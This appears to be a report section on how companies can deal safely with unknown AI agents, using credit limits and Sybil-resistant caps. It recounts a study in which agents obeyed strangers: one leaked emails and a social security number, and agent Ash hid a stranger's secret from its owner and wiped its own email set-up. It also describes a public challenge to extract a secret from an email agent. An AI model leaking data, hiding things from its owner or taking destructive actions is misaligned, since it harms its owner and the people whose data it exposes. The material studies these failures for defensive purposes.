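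The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, unless a request looked obviously harmful. One researcher invented an urgent problem and asked an agent, Ash, for a list of recent emails. Ash supplied 124 records, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number and bank details included.

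Ash also agreed to keep a stranger's secret from its owner. When the stranger asked it to delete the email containing the secret, Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it wiped its own email set-up. The owner could no longer use email through Ash, but the email remained on the provider's server. After Ash posted about this on Moltbook, an agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on a public "arrests" list for stealing credentials. In a reputation system, a distorted accusation like that could count against an agent in later deals.

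These cases show that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to measure how often. Most of the pressure came from people, not other agents. Some attacks failed, including attempts to get help forging emails. The agents also had far more access than any stranger's request required, so the study shows the danger of open access without testing tight limits.

A public challenge came closer to such a test. Willison (2026) describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw agent and try to extract a secret. The agent's prompt forbade it to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands from an email or send data elsewhere. Nobody had succeeded after about 6,000 attempts.

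The agent ran on Opus 4.6, while the worst email leaks in the laboratory came from agents on Kimi K2.5, so part of the difference is probably due to the model. The task was also easier because the agent never had a legitimate reason to share the secret, whereas a sales agent has to tell strangers some things and not others. Defending the secret still cost $500 in model use, or about 8 cents an attempt, and Google suspended the agent's account because of the volume of mail.

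### Refuse strangers or limit them

A company can refuse to deal with any agent it doesn't know. This policy is inexpensive and easy to explain, but it works only on agents that identify themselves as agents. It also favours agents from large platforms over those that people run at home without an issuer.

Suppose the roaster instead lets unknown cafés' agents order up to $200 of coffee on credit. It makes $20 on an order that the café pays for and loses $180 on one that it doesn't. Serving strangers is then profitable as long as fewer than one in ten fail to pay, even without counting repeat business.

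However, a limit for each customer offers little protection against a Sybil attack. One cheat with 50 names could take $10,000 of coffee. The roaster needs a limit on the total unpaid orders from all strangers, such as $1,000 at any time. Five fake customers could then use up the allowance and shut out honest ones, but the roaster's loss would stay small. Payment in advance would move the risk from the roaster to the cafés, which would then be in the chain's position with Harbour Coffee.

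The chain can offer to pay Harbour on delivery. If Harbour insists on payment first, the chain can order a single sack and risk $290. If the sack arrives, the chain has first-hand evidence that fake reviewers cannot alter, and it can raise the amount it will prepay. It should do so slowly, because a patient cheat may deliver honestly until it receives a large order. If Harbour makes $40 a sack and sells the chain one a month, a year of honest trade earns it $480, much less than it would gain by keeping a $4,060 prepayment.

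When the company can cap its loss in advance, dealing with unknown agents under limits therefore seems better than refusing them. Reid and colleagues recommend a written policy stating which unknown agents the company will deal with, for how much, after what checks, and when it will withdraw. Refusing is better when no cap can contain the harm, such as when an unknown agent asks for the cafés' sales figures, asks the company to change a supplier's bank details, or recommends a tool to install.
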